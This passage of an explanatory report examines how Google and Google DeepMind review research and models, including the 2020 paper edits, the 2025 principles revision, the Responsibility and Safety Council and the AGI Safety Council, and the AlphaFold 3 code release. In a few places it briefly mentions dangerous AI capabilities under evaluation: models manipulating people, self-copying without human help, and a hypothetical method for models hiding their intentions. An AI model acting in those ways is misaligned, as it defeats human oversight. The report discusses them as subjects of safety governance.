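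Reuters found at least three papers whose authors had been asked not to show Google's technology in a bad light. A senior manager told the authors whose paper covered recommendation systems like YouTube's to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from "the real challenges". They had warned in the draft that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, but in the published version they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed every reference to Google products. The published paper no longer credited Google's researchers, and Reuters could not establish why.

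In another paper, about AI for understanding a foreign language, researchers softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes. Reuters had only one source for the request to do so, so this is the least well supported of the three examples.

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. In February 2021 co-author Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues a list of the edits. Reuters saw the email and described it in a report published by BusinessLIVE as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Carlini wrote that company lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks",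 and to delete references to Google technology, the finding about copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive".

Google declined to comment on the December report. Dean had already said that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its reviews, because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". Google answered Carlini's complaint by saying that it had no objection to the paper's subject, but had edited the text thoroughly because it had found some legal terms used inaccurately.

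That explanation is plausible for "breach", which has a legal meaning, and perhaps for the statements about copyright. It does not account for "concerns" or "dangers", which are ordinary words, or for the deletion of references to Google technology. The company attached conditions to the paper before publishing it, but the reviewers left in the central result, that language models leak private data. The material removed was mostly about who might be responsible and how worried readers should be.

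Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. Google may have reviewed the paper under a different procedure, although people often discuss it together with the sensitive topics review.

### The changes promised in 2021

Google's research leaders announced changes to research review at a staff meeting in February 2021, and Reuters heard a recording. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide scientists through review. Everyone would have it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to get used to the discomfort of research that criticized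 the company.

Dean also apologized for how he had handled Gebru's departure, Gadgets 360 reported, in comments that Pichai sent to employees and Bloomberg reviewed. He was still criticizing her paper at the staff meeting, so the apology doesn't seem to have covered the decision to block it. The same month, Google fired Mitchell for moving files out of the company. She said she had done so to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

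In its progress report for 2021, Google wrote that after "a prominent researcher left" it had updated its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency". Google does not appear to have published the questionnaire or the new rules. Outsiders could not check whether a manager could still refuse a paper without giving written reasons, though researchers inside the company may have found the process much clearer.

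### From a central team to the Responsible AI Council

In 2022, Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of its global affairs division, and called this a "milestone moment" that would make governance more centralized. WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some staff feared what the move would mean, and that Google later divided the team. In 2026, Google moved Google DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs as well.

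Google presented the later changes as growth. It said it was spreading its AI Principles work across different functions and building it into enterprise risk management, the system a company uses to track threats to its business. It completed more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. The increase is evidence that Google was not simply abandoning the reviews, though it doesn't show how strict they were.

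Most of the 2023 reviews concerned turning generative AI research models into products and features. Reviewers checked early product designs against the principles, existing and expected laws, and technical standards. This process can catch a product that breaks a privacy law, but it is not obvious how it would apply to papers, which few such laws would cover.

In the same year Google created the Responsible AI Council, a senior company-wide body separate from Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind told the British government in October 2023 that the Responsible AI Council included senior executives and considered new or especially risky questions about building and releasing models.

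Its job sounds much like that of the Advanced Technology Review Council, since both brought together senior executives to consider the hardest cases. It may have replaced that council, but Google DeepMind did not say so. The company also did not explain how a case would reach it, name its members, or mention papers. Unpublished research could still come before it if the research involved a high-risk model.

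### What changed in February 2025

Google replaced the 2018 principles on 4 February 2025. The new version had three objectives instead of seven: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others* noted that the list was still in place the week before.

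In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis, who heads the laboratory whose work the council reviews, defended this change to the council's standard in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president.

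The principles still called for projects whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", and Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) described this weighing of benefits against risks as central to them. They also still referred to human rights and international law, but as standards Google would aim to align with and no longer as grounds for a flat refusal.

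The 2025 change to the AI Principles matters to the council because its official task is to review work against them. Suppose a team proposed a system whose main purpose was to guide weapons. Under the 2018 text, a council member could have objected that Google did not build such systems, and the team would have had to show that the rule did not apply. Since 2025, the member would have to argue that the risks are too great, and the team could answer with benefits, such as fewer civilian deaths. The council could still advise against the project, but others might reasonably dispute its judgement.

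The effect on papers is probably smaller. The old list restricted what Google would design or deploy, so it never clearly prohibited a publication. A reviewer worried about the viral mutation paper would have weighed its benefits against its risks both before and after 2025. The change would matter more for a paper from a weapons or surveillance project, because the old rules might have stopped the project before anyone wrote the paper.

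The revision also showed that Google controls the standard used to review DeepMind's research. DeepMind had once reviewed its research against its own Operating Principles, which contained the same four refusals. After the council adopted Google's principles, Google could remove those refusals by changing a company-wide document. The public record does not show whether anyone consulted the council first.

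### Whether a Google DeepMind paper must pass both reviews

Before the merger, the two systems probably covered different people. Dean was writing to Google's research division when he said that all external papers needed approval, and DeepMind had its own committee in London. The merger brought researchers from both systems into one laboratory.

Google DeepMind's letter of October 2023 shows that company-wide and laboratory reviews coexisted afterwards. In it, the laboratory described a central Google team that carried out ethical reviews before launch, as well as the Responsible AI Council and its own council. But the letter was about models and applications. Neither Google nor Google DeepMind appears to have said whether a paper from the laboratory must also go through Google's paper approval process, or whether PubApprove still exists in its 2020 form.

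They also have not said which review would prevail in a disagreement. If a paper needed both approvals, a refusal from either would hold it, at least until someone more senior stepped in. Google would probably win a serious dispute, since it owns the laboratory and writes the principles that the council applies, and its executives overturned an approval in 2020. This is an inference from ownership and one old case, not from any rule that Google has published. By 2025 Google DeepMind was also applying its own embargo to some papers, so it had at least some say over publication, whether or not Google's process applied as well.

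## The council after the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, 2023–2024

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Brain, an AI team in its Google Research division, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, became chief executive of the new unit. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep up with its competitors. They reported that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, would stop managing large teams and become the company's chief scientist.

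DeepMind had the IRC and its own Operating Principles, while Brain's researchers had worked under Google's AI Principles and its system for clearing papers. Company-wide teams ran Google's reviews, and those teams did not join the new laboratory. Google's research on responsible AI also stayed outside the laboratory, in a Google Research division now led by James Manyika. DeepMind's committee therefore seems to have been the only review body that either side brought into the merger.

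In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) did not tell staff what would happen to that committee. He promised to build AI "safely and responsibly", and said that doing so would require greater speed and simpler decision-making. He also announced a new Scientific Board to oversee research progress and direction. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the first author of DeepMind's 2022 account of the IRC, would lead the board, and Hassabis would choose its members with Kavukcuoglu, Dean, Zoubin Ghahramani and Shane Legg. At Google, Dean had blocked the language-model paper in 2020, and Ghahramani had worked on clarifying the "sensitive topics" rules. The board could influence which research the laboratory did, and so which papers its staff wrote, but Hassabis described no role for it in approving them.

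### One model's path to the council

The fullest description of the council's procedure is in a letter Google DeepMind sent to the British government in October 2023. Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, and its technology secretary had asked the company how it handled seven areas of safety. Six companies published their policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Google DeepMind's letter is more detailed than its website, but it describes how the company reviewed models, and the same steps may not have applied to papers.

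When researchers propose a new model or plan to update an existing one, the laboratory's Responsible Development and Innovation team first works with them to find out whether the work poses ethical or safety risks.

The photograph model could read a street sign aloud for a blind person. A user might also show it a stranger's face and ask how educated the person is. A photograph rarely reveals this, so a model that answers may be repeating stereotypes. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a paper by staff of Google DeepMind and Google Research, gives this kind of question as an example.

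If the model may pose risks, the two teams write an Ethics and Safety Assessment together. This standard document describes the model's risks and benefits, how they might come about, and the safeguards the developers plan to add. The teams revise it as the model develops. An early version for the photograph model might list guesses about education or religion as a risk and propose training the model to decline questions that ask for them.

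A team that wants to train a model on a dataset applies to a dedicated data team. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff help review where the data came from, what it contains and what its licence allows. The company may filter the data before anyone uses it. Google DeepMind said that commercial staff take part in this review, but did not mention them when it described the council.

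The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model does. Weidinger and colleagues divided evaluations into two kinds. Developers run "development evaluations" throughout their work to see whether the model is improving. Before deciding on a public release, the company also runs "assurance evaluations" with questions the developers have not seen, because a team could train its model to do well on known questions without making it safer.

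In October 2023, the tests for Google DeepMind's released language models covered harmful content and fairness. The company was still developing tests for whether a model could do more extreme things, such as help with biological weapons, attack computers, manipulate people, or copy itself without human help.

Test results alone cannot determine whether a model should be released. If the photograph model made stereotyped guesses in 2 per cent of conversations, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. In its letter, Google DeepMind called the choice of what is "safe enough" a normative decision that someone must make "in a legitimate way". It did not assign that decision to the council, although a body that weighs risks against benefits would be an obvious candidate to make it.

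Google DeepMind also consults outside experts for many assessments. They are most useful for risks that tests measure badly, such as gradual effects on society. The company again gave the AlphaFold database as an example.

The council then considers the assessment and the test results. In this example it might recommend that the team continue, provided the model refuses to guess at private traits and passes another round of tests in several languages. It could also recommend that the team stop.

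Gemini, the family of models that Google introduced in December 2023, illustrates some of these steps. Weidinger and colleagues reported that the council met before the first release to learn about the assurance evaluations, so that its members could interpret the results when they arrived. Weidinger and colleagues also reported that reviews of early models combining text with images or other media showed a need for better ways to measure discriminatory bias across those combinations, and that staff adopted some existing tests and developed new ones.

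The company also wrote that the council could prompt new safeguards, such as SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated images. If these accounts are right, the council's discussions led to technical work. But in each case the laboratory did additional work, and nobody reported that a model was held back until that work was finished.

### What "recommendations" leaves open

According to the letter, the council "makes recommendations about whether to proceed" with developing or deploying a model, and about the safety and ethics "stipulations" under which a project should continue. This counts as advising in the earlier table. The word "stipulations" usually suggests requirements, but the council only recommends them.

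Google DeepMind did not say who received the recommendations, whether that person had to respond to them, or what happened to a team that accepted a condition and then failed to meet it. The council may have been purely advisory, or everyone may have treated its advice as final.

Later in the same letter, the company wrote that its safety research informs "the decisions taken by groups like our Responsibility and Safety Council". Perhaps the drafters used "decisions" loosely, or perhaps the council's recommendations usually determined the outcome in practice. The first passage deserves more weight because the company wrote it to explain the council's job, while the second mentions the council only in passing.

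The letter also describes developers putting safeguards in place "in parallel" with the council's sessions. This is efficient, since a team doesn't have to wait for senior people to find time to meet. It also suggests that projects normally continued during a review. A recommendation to stop would then be harder to accept, because the company would already have put months of work into the project.

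The company was considering a stricter arrangement for future models. It would assign each model a risk category before training, based on how similar models had performed, with some margin for error. The developers would then apply the safeguards for that category. Anyone who wanted to relax them could ask an "expert committee" to review the evidence and change the category.

This would make delay much less dangerous, because the safeguards would presumably remain if the expert committee could not agree. A recommendation, by contrast, has no effect until someone acts on it. But Google DeepMind was only exploring the idea in 2023 and did not say that the council would serve as the committee.

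### Senior leaders in place of specialists

Google DeepMind told the British government that the council was "a rotating set" of its senior leaders, designed to represent different teams and functions. In 2022 DeepMind had described its committee as a mix of specialists. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since leaders can also be experts, and Weidinger and colleagues called the council "a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts" in April 2024. Still, the company had begun to emphasise rank in describing the members.

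Rank can make a review body more effective. The head of a large research group can assign people to test a model for another month, which an ethicist could only request. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that part of the role of the laboratory's governance bodies is "to steer and request work in safety-critical areas", and such requests are harder to refuse when they come from senior people. A project leader would also hesitate to ignore advice that the heads of several other teams agreed on, even if it were not binding.

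Senior members may also hear about a project earlier. By the time a specialist on a review committee sees a manuscript, the authors may have promised it to a conference and the product team may have built the method into its plans. A research director could object while the project is still an idea.

A council of leaders probably has less expertise in evaluation than a committee of specialists would. The briefing before Gemini's release was a sensible precaution, but specialists would hardly have needed it. Leaders who depend on a summary may not notice that a test measures the wrong thing or that an assessment omits an awkward result.

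The specialists still wrote the assessments and ran the tests. But they now had to raise any doubts through a document or a presentation, when some of them could previously have done so as members of the committee. How much this mattered depends on how freely staff could speak at the meetings, which the company did not describe.

Seniority can also reduce independence. The old committee was never independent of the company, since all its members were employees, but a senior leader is more likely to be responsible for the model under review or for another that depends on it. Members may also review a colleague's project less strictly if their own is next. Rotation limits this problem somewhat, because no fixed group can trade favours for long, but it also removes people just as they become experienced reviewers.

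The merger may have made this more serious by bringing the laboratory closer to Google's products. Hassabis announced that Eli Collins would join his leadership team as vice president of product. None of the specialists on DeepMind's 2022 list had an obviously commercial job, but a council meant to represent the laboratory's "functions" could reasonably include someone from product. Google DeepMind did not say whether Collins or any other product leader had a seat. It also did not disclose how many members the council had, their terms, who chose them, or whether they had to step aside when their own work came up.

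*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives co-chair Helen King's title at the time as senior director of responsibility, which suggests that she managed at least some of the people who prepared cases for the council. This arrangement would help the council understand its cases, but a co-chair might find it awkward to tell colleagues that her own team had missed something.

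A change from specialists to senior leaders could affect papers as well as models. Senior leaders probably have less time to read a manuscript closely. They are also better able than most ethicists to see what a rival laboratory might learn from it, so they might be more inclined to raise commercial concerns. There is no evidence that the council discussed such concerns in 2023 or 2024.

### From "papers" to "research"

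In 2022 DeepMind's committee evaluated "projects, papers, and collaborations", but the company later wrote that the council evaluated "research, projects and collaborations". The phrases are so similar that someone probably edited the first to make the second. The later phrase omits "papers", the only word that clearly referred to publications.

It is difficult to say when the description of the council changed. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, an undated web page from before the merger, described the company's safety and ethics teams but mentioned no review committee. TNW still used much of the old description in June 2023. The letter of October 2023 used neither of the old phrases and described the council's task as "helping to uphold our AI Principles".

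The earliest dated example of the new phrase is in slides that Belias presented in September 2024. The phrase may be up to a year older, because Weidinger and colleagues had already cited a 2023 version of the company's responsibility page when they described the council. Their citation does not include the page's wording, however, and web searches found no archived copy that would narrow the date of the change, so it can only be placed between September 2022 and September 2024.

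The new wording could reflect a real change in the council's job. The merger brought in many researchers whose papers had gone through Google's approval process, and a council of busy leaders might have been glad to let someone else review papers. The company could then have chosen a vaguer but still defensible word.

The new wording may have a more ordinary explanation. "Research" normally includes papers, so an editor may have thought the new phrase was broader or simply better. The word also suits a laboratory that increasingly announced its work through models and products. If the company had deliberately removed papers from the council's remit, it would have had some reason to avoid the word "research", since most readers would assume it included papers.

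The wording therefore doesn't show whether the council continued to review papers. A charter could settle the question, as could an author's account of taking a manuscript to the council. The letter to the British government is little help, because its section on sharing information doesn't mention the council or identify who decided what to share. In that section, Google DeepMind said that it and Google had together produced the largest share of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, and that some information might be more suitable for sharing inside the company or with product developers than with the public.

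### The ethics committee for studies of people

Some Google DeepMind papers name an internal committee that approved the work. That committee is the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC), which reviews studies with human participants, and not the council.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, reported that HuBREC had approved their experiment on how groups manage a shared resource. They described HuBREC as a committee run within Google DeepMind but staffed and chaired by academics from outside the company. They recruited people through a crowdsourcing website and placed them in groups of four. The final data came from 4,952 participants.

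*Recourse for reclamation* (2024) used a much smaller group, 30 volunteers from inside Google DeepMind. Each tried one chatbot with a fixed filter on its replies and another with an adjustable filter. HuBREC gave the plan a numbered "favorable opinion". Nobody outside the company has a record of this kind for a decision by the Responsibility and Safety Council.

Both papers concern permission to carry out a study. The committee must review a study's plan before anyone takes part, when there are no results and usually no manuscript. A favourable opinion means that the researchers planned to treat participants properly, not that anyone at Google DeepMind had cleared the finished paper for publication or considered whether the results might help someone cause harm.

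The committee also affected how models were tested. The company pays people to provoke a model into unsafe replies, which can expose them to disturbing material. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that such tests "required ethical and legal approvals before launch", and that a "Human Behavioural Research Committee", presumably the same body, checked the plans for protecting the testers. The protections included special training, limits on hours, a clear right to opt out, and a living wage.

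The company used firmer language about this committee than about the council, saying that certain tests could not begin without the committee's approval, while the council made recommendations. The committee's outside members also gave it a kind of independence that a panel of senior leaders lacks. This does not make it more powerful overall, because its job is much narrower. The company could still have good reason to withhold a paper from a study that protected every participant.

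Researchers have a practical reason to name HuBREC in their papers, since journals commonly ask for proof of ethical approval when a study involves people. Journals don't generally ask whether an employer's safety council read the manuscript, so if a paper doesn't mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, that is only weak evidence that the council did not review it.

### The AGI Safety Council

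The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, probably dates from about the end of 2023. The company did not include it when listing the key parts of its review process in October 2023, but Weidinger and colleagues described it in April 2024, citing the 2023 version of the company's website. The council may have existed earlier without the company mentioning it.

In a job advertisement from spring 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that this council was concerned with extreme risks from AGI, "whether from misalignment, misuse, or structural risks". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. Structural risks arise from the way many people, companies or AI systems interact, even if none of them does anything obviously wrong. For example, several companies might each skip safety tests because they fear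 the others will release a model first.

The company was looking for an AGI Safety Manager to run the council's operations and write analyses to inform its decisions. The manager would be the "first operational hire" to support the council and would help define its role and how it operated. In spring 2024, the council had a leader and a subject but apparently no dedicated staff or settled procedure, as is normal for a new committee. Early descriptions of the council are therefore better evidence of the company's intentions for it than of its actual work.

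The manager would join the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which already helped prepare the assessments that the Responsibility and Safety Council read. Sharing staff should help the two councils exchange information, but it could also lead them to make the same mistakes if both relied on the same people to judge which projects were worrying.

Dragan and colleagues gave the clearest description of how the two councils divide their work. The AGI Safety Council analyses risks and good practice, and recommends safety measures. It also "works closely with" the Responsibility and Safety Council to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Neither council seems to be in charge of the other, and the company has not explained what happens if they disagree.

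A paper could easily concern both the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. Suppose researchers found a training method that made models much better at hiding their intentions, and wanted to publish it so that others could develop defences. The AGI Safety Council's remit would include the danger from more capable future models, and the Responsibility and Safety Council's would include whether the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks under the AI Principles. The company's descriptions of the councils do not specify which would consider the paper first, whether they would consider it together, or whether the researchers would have to consult either before publishing.

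Legg, who led the AGI Safety Council, also helped choose the Scientific Board in 2023, so he had a say in the direction of research as well as in its safety. This probably helped the council learn of important projects early. It also gave him a stake in the success of the research he was supposed to scrutinise, much as the senior leaders on the other council had.

### The responsible AI teams move in

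For a year after the merger, Google's main research groups on responsible AI remained in Google Research, while Google DeepMind built the largest models. In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind to be closer to the people developing the models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety organisation, where it was investing more in testing.

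Pichai announced these moves alongside a larger transfer of all the remaining model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google introduced his note as a set of changes to "improve velocity and execution". He argued that the new arrangement would also clarify who was responsible for safety at each stage. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) repeated this argument in May and said that the company had "consolidated" its responsible AI work, although the teams had gone to two different parts of the company.

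One reasonable argument for the change is that a researcher in another division who studies bias may first see a model when it is nearly finished, and then can do little except criticise it. Weidinger and colleagues likewise argued that evaluations during training can shape a model more than evaluations just before release. People who work beside the developers can also learn things that no one would put in a formal document.

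The transfer risked making the reviewers dependent on the people they review. The responsible AI teams and the model builders now both worked under Hassabis, who would have to settle any serious dispute between them. Before the transfer, an objection from Google Research would at least have come from a division with a different head. It is doubtful that this gave much protection, since executives at Google Research had blocked the language-model paper in 2020.

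Neither Pichai nor Google said that the transfer changed the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google announced no new members, wider remit or different procedure, and Google DeepMind did not mention the transfer in its later descriptions of the council. The transfer may still have given the council more specialists to consult and more people to prepare its cases.

The move made it more important to know which approval process the laboratory's papers had to pass. Responsible AI researchers write about subjects such as bias, and Google had applied extra checks to some of these subjects in 2020. From April 2024, the researchers who moved would publish as employees of Google DeepMind.

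## The AlphaFold 3 paper and its withheld code, 2024

On 8 May 2024, a few weeks after Google moved its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, the laboratory published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3. The model predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, which could help people design drugs and might also help them design poisons. The company publicly described its biosecurity review and named the council as one of the reviewers. It also withheld the model's code, which makes the case useful for distinguishing safety reasons for withholding research from commercial ones.

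### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

The original AlphaFold mainly predicted the shapes of single proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described a model that takes a list of molecules and predicts how their atoms will be arranged when the molecules join. The list can include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include many drugs. The model starts with a random cloud of atoms, adjusts it over many steps until it reaches a structure, and produces confidence scores for the result.

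In the developers' tests, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76 per cent of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier software, according to Kahn (2024) in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes*. For interactions with DNA, the figures were 65 and 28 per cent. Abramson and colleagues also reported a marked improvement in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets.

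Many drugs and poisons work by attaching to a protein. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how an antibody binds to a virus, which raises the same dual-use problem as the hypothetical paper on viral mutations. The model does not propose poisons or mutations. A user has to supply a candidate, judge whether the prediction is reliable, and then make the molecule in a laboratory, which takes specialised skill.

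### The company's biosecurity review

Google DeepMind explained its reasoning on the day of the launch in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*. Griffin, Howard and colleagues wrote that the company had consulted more than 50 experts while developing AlphaFold, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. These probably include many of the 30 or so specialists who advised on the first release, since Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024) said the consultations covered "successive AlphaFold models". Neither account named the experts or reported whether any objected.

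The laboratory's Responsible Development and Innovation team then prepared an Ethics and Safety Assessment with the AlphaFold team and outside experts. They considered how likely each risk and benefit was and how large its effects might be. They also compared AlphaFold 3 with what was already available, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of about 200,000 structures determined by experiment, some from viruses and other pathogens.

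Griffin and colleagues discussed two general worries about AI and biology. The first is that a chatbot could explain to an attacker how to obtain or use a dangerous agent. This did not apply to AlphaFold because it is not a language model. The second is that specialised biology models could help people design more harmful toxins or more transmissible pathogens. Griffin and colleagues replied that AlphaFold is not a design tool, though they conceded that it had supported progress in protein design. They knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI model to cause harm in this way.

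Predicting structures is different from designing proteins, but the distinction offers limited reassurance because a designer can use a good predictor to test one candidate after another. Outside scientists had already adapted the open code of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, for protein design. A full assessment would need to consider what people could build from AlphaFold 3 as well as its intended uses. Griffin and colleagues may have considered both, but they did not publish their assessment, and their summary contains no misuse scenarios or test results.

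They concluded that AlphaFold 3 could be released safely and "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available prediction tools. This relative standard is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an attacker can download something equally useful. It is weaker over several releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release failing the test.

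Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, gave Kahn a slightly different conclusion, saying that the potential benefits far outweighed the marginal risk. He and Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research, co-wrote both the *Nature* paper and the biosecurity document, so the public account of the review came partly from people whose work was being reviewed.

#### The council's part

Griffin and colleagues did name the council, writing that it had reviewed the Ethics and Safety Assessment and "provided further feedback on the release". This is some of the best evidence of the council's involvement with specific published research, and it matches the procedure Google DeepMind had described to the British government seven months earlier.

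The earlier table lists "feedback" as advising. Griffin and colleagues did not report what the feedback was, whether it changed the release, or who made the final decision. They wrote that "we" concluded AlphaFold 3 was safe to release, but did not specify who "we" were. They described the council as reviewing the assessment, not the manuscript, so its members may never have read the paper submitted to *Nature*.

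The document is further evidence that the council is the old IRC under a new name. Griffin and colleagues wrote that the council had worked closely with the research teams since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021, and DeepMind had credited the IRC with endorsing that release.

#### What the web server allowed

The company kept the model private and let researchers use it for non-commercial work through a free website, AlphaFold Server. It first limited each user to 10 predictions a day and later raised the limit to 20. Users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list, so nobody outside the company could test the model on a newly invented drug.

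The server also blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues presented this as an experiment in screening requests, meant to provide lessons for "future, more powerful" models, and promised to keep it narrow to avoid obstructing useful research. It was the only restriction on users that they justified on biosecurity grounds. The fixed list of small molecules would have hindered someone testing a new poison, but they did not describe it as a safety measure.

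### A paper without code

*Nature* published the paper with pseudocode, an outline of the model's algorithms that a computer cannot run. Johnson (2024) pointed out in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that the journal's editorial policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications".

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the paper's peer reviewers, asked for the code several times and did not get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, and *Nature* did not show him the revised manuscript before publication.

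Dunbrack then joined Wankowicz, Beltrao and seven other scientists in writing an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that reviewers could not properly check a model they could not run, and that ten predictions a day were too few for other researchers to check it after publication. The ban on new molecules meant that outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then researchers might not be able to confirm that it matched the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had received the credit of a scientific publication for a level of disclosure that suited an announcement on its own website. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

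Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She said the journal considers many factors when deciding whether authors must share code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", and that it arranges alternatives such as pseudocode. This described the journal's general practice, and she did not quite say that biosecurity had decided this case. In an editorial later that month, the journal gave another reason, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never goes through peer review, so journals should work with companies to get more of it published.

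Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that this looked like a double standard, since academics have to provide their code. The editorial's argument still has some force, because if *Nature* had insisted on the code, the company could have put the paper on its own website without outside review. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have done that or released the code, as it had with AlphaFold 2.

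### The release in November 2024

Soon after the letter appeared, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, said they were working to release the model for academic use within six months. The company released the code and weights on 11 November, and *Addendum* (2024) added a link to the code on 27 November.

The code was released under a licence that forbade commercial use, as Elofsson noted in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Researchers have to request the weights through Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, giving their name, country and organisation, and Google can refuse anyone at its sole discretion. Only non-commercial organisations qualify. They may not share the weights with outsiders or use the model's predictions to train a similar model, and each copy contains an identifier that would help Google trace a leak.

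By June 2026 Google DeepMind had relaxed the terms for the code but not for the weights. The *AlphaFold 3* code page listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A drug company could therefore use the code but would have to train its own weights, which is the expensive part.

### Why the company withheld the code

Kohli gave the clearest statement of motive in an interview with *Nature*'s news team, which Johnson quoted. He said the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". This is strong evidence that the company withheld the code for commercial reasons, because Kohli was a senior author of the paper and volunteered a reason that did the company's reputation little good.

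The restrictions suited Isomorphic's business. DeepMind spun the company out in 2021, and Hassabis was running both when the paper appeared. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 on its own projects and had partnerships with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis, which BioWorld valued at $3 billion in January 2024. A cell biologist studying one natural protein could get most of what they needed from the server, but rival drug companies could not use it at all, and academics could not use it to test new drugs.

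Isomorphic's later conduct supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 it announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, which it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. The technical report gave results but little about the system's design or training, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* said in August 2026 that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction within Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

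The case that biosecurity was the reason for withholding the code is weaker. A server does have safety advantages, since its owner can block requests and change the rules, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. The company used that control to block some viral sequences. But Griffin and colleagues never gave biosecurity as a reason, and their conclusion that the model added no material risk counts against it. The November release is also hard to reconcile with a serious biosecurity objection. The server's block presumably does not apply to people running the weights on their own computers, and the company did not explain what had made the model safer to share since May. The conditions summarised on the request form cover commercial use, rival models and copying, but do not mention pathogens or toxins.

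The pseudocode is more ambiguous evidence of why the company withheld the code. It would not help an amateur, but a skilled group could use it to rebuild the model, and AlQuraishi's team started trying almost immediately. Publishing it would have been an odd choice if the company had feared a well-equipped attacker. Even so, a delay of some months would have been worth something to Isomorphic.

Google DeepMind had previously cited safety when it withheld parts of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts which small changes to human proteins cause disease. When it published AlphaMissense in September 2023, it released the code but kept back parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". According to Johnson, the company's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert had assessed that decision. The company withheld more of AlphaFold 3 but did not cite safety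 as the reason.

Commercial interest is therefore a much better supported reason for withholding the code than biosecurity, which probably explains little beyond the blocked sequences. This does not show that the council considered the commercial question. It may have advised only on risk, found little, and left others to decide how much to release. AlphaFold 3 also belonged partly to Isomorphic, a separate company over which the council has no known authority, so the council could have recommended full openness without being able to enforce it.

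### AlphaGenome

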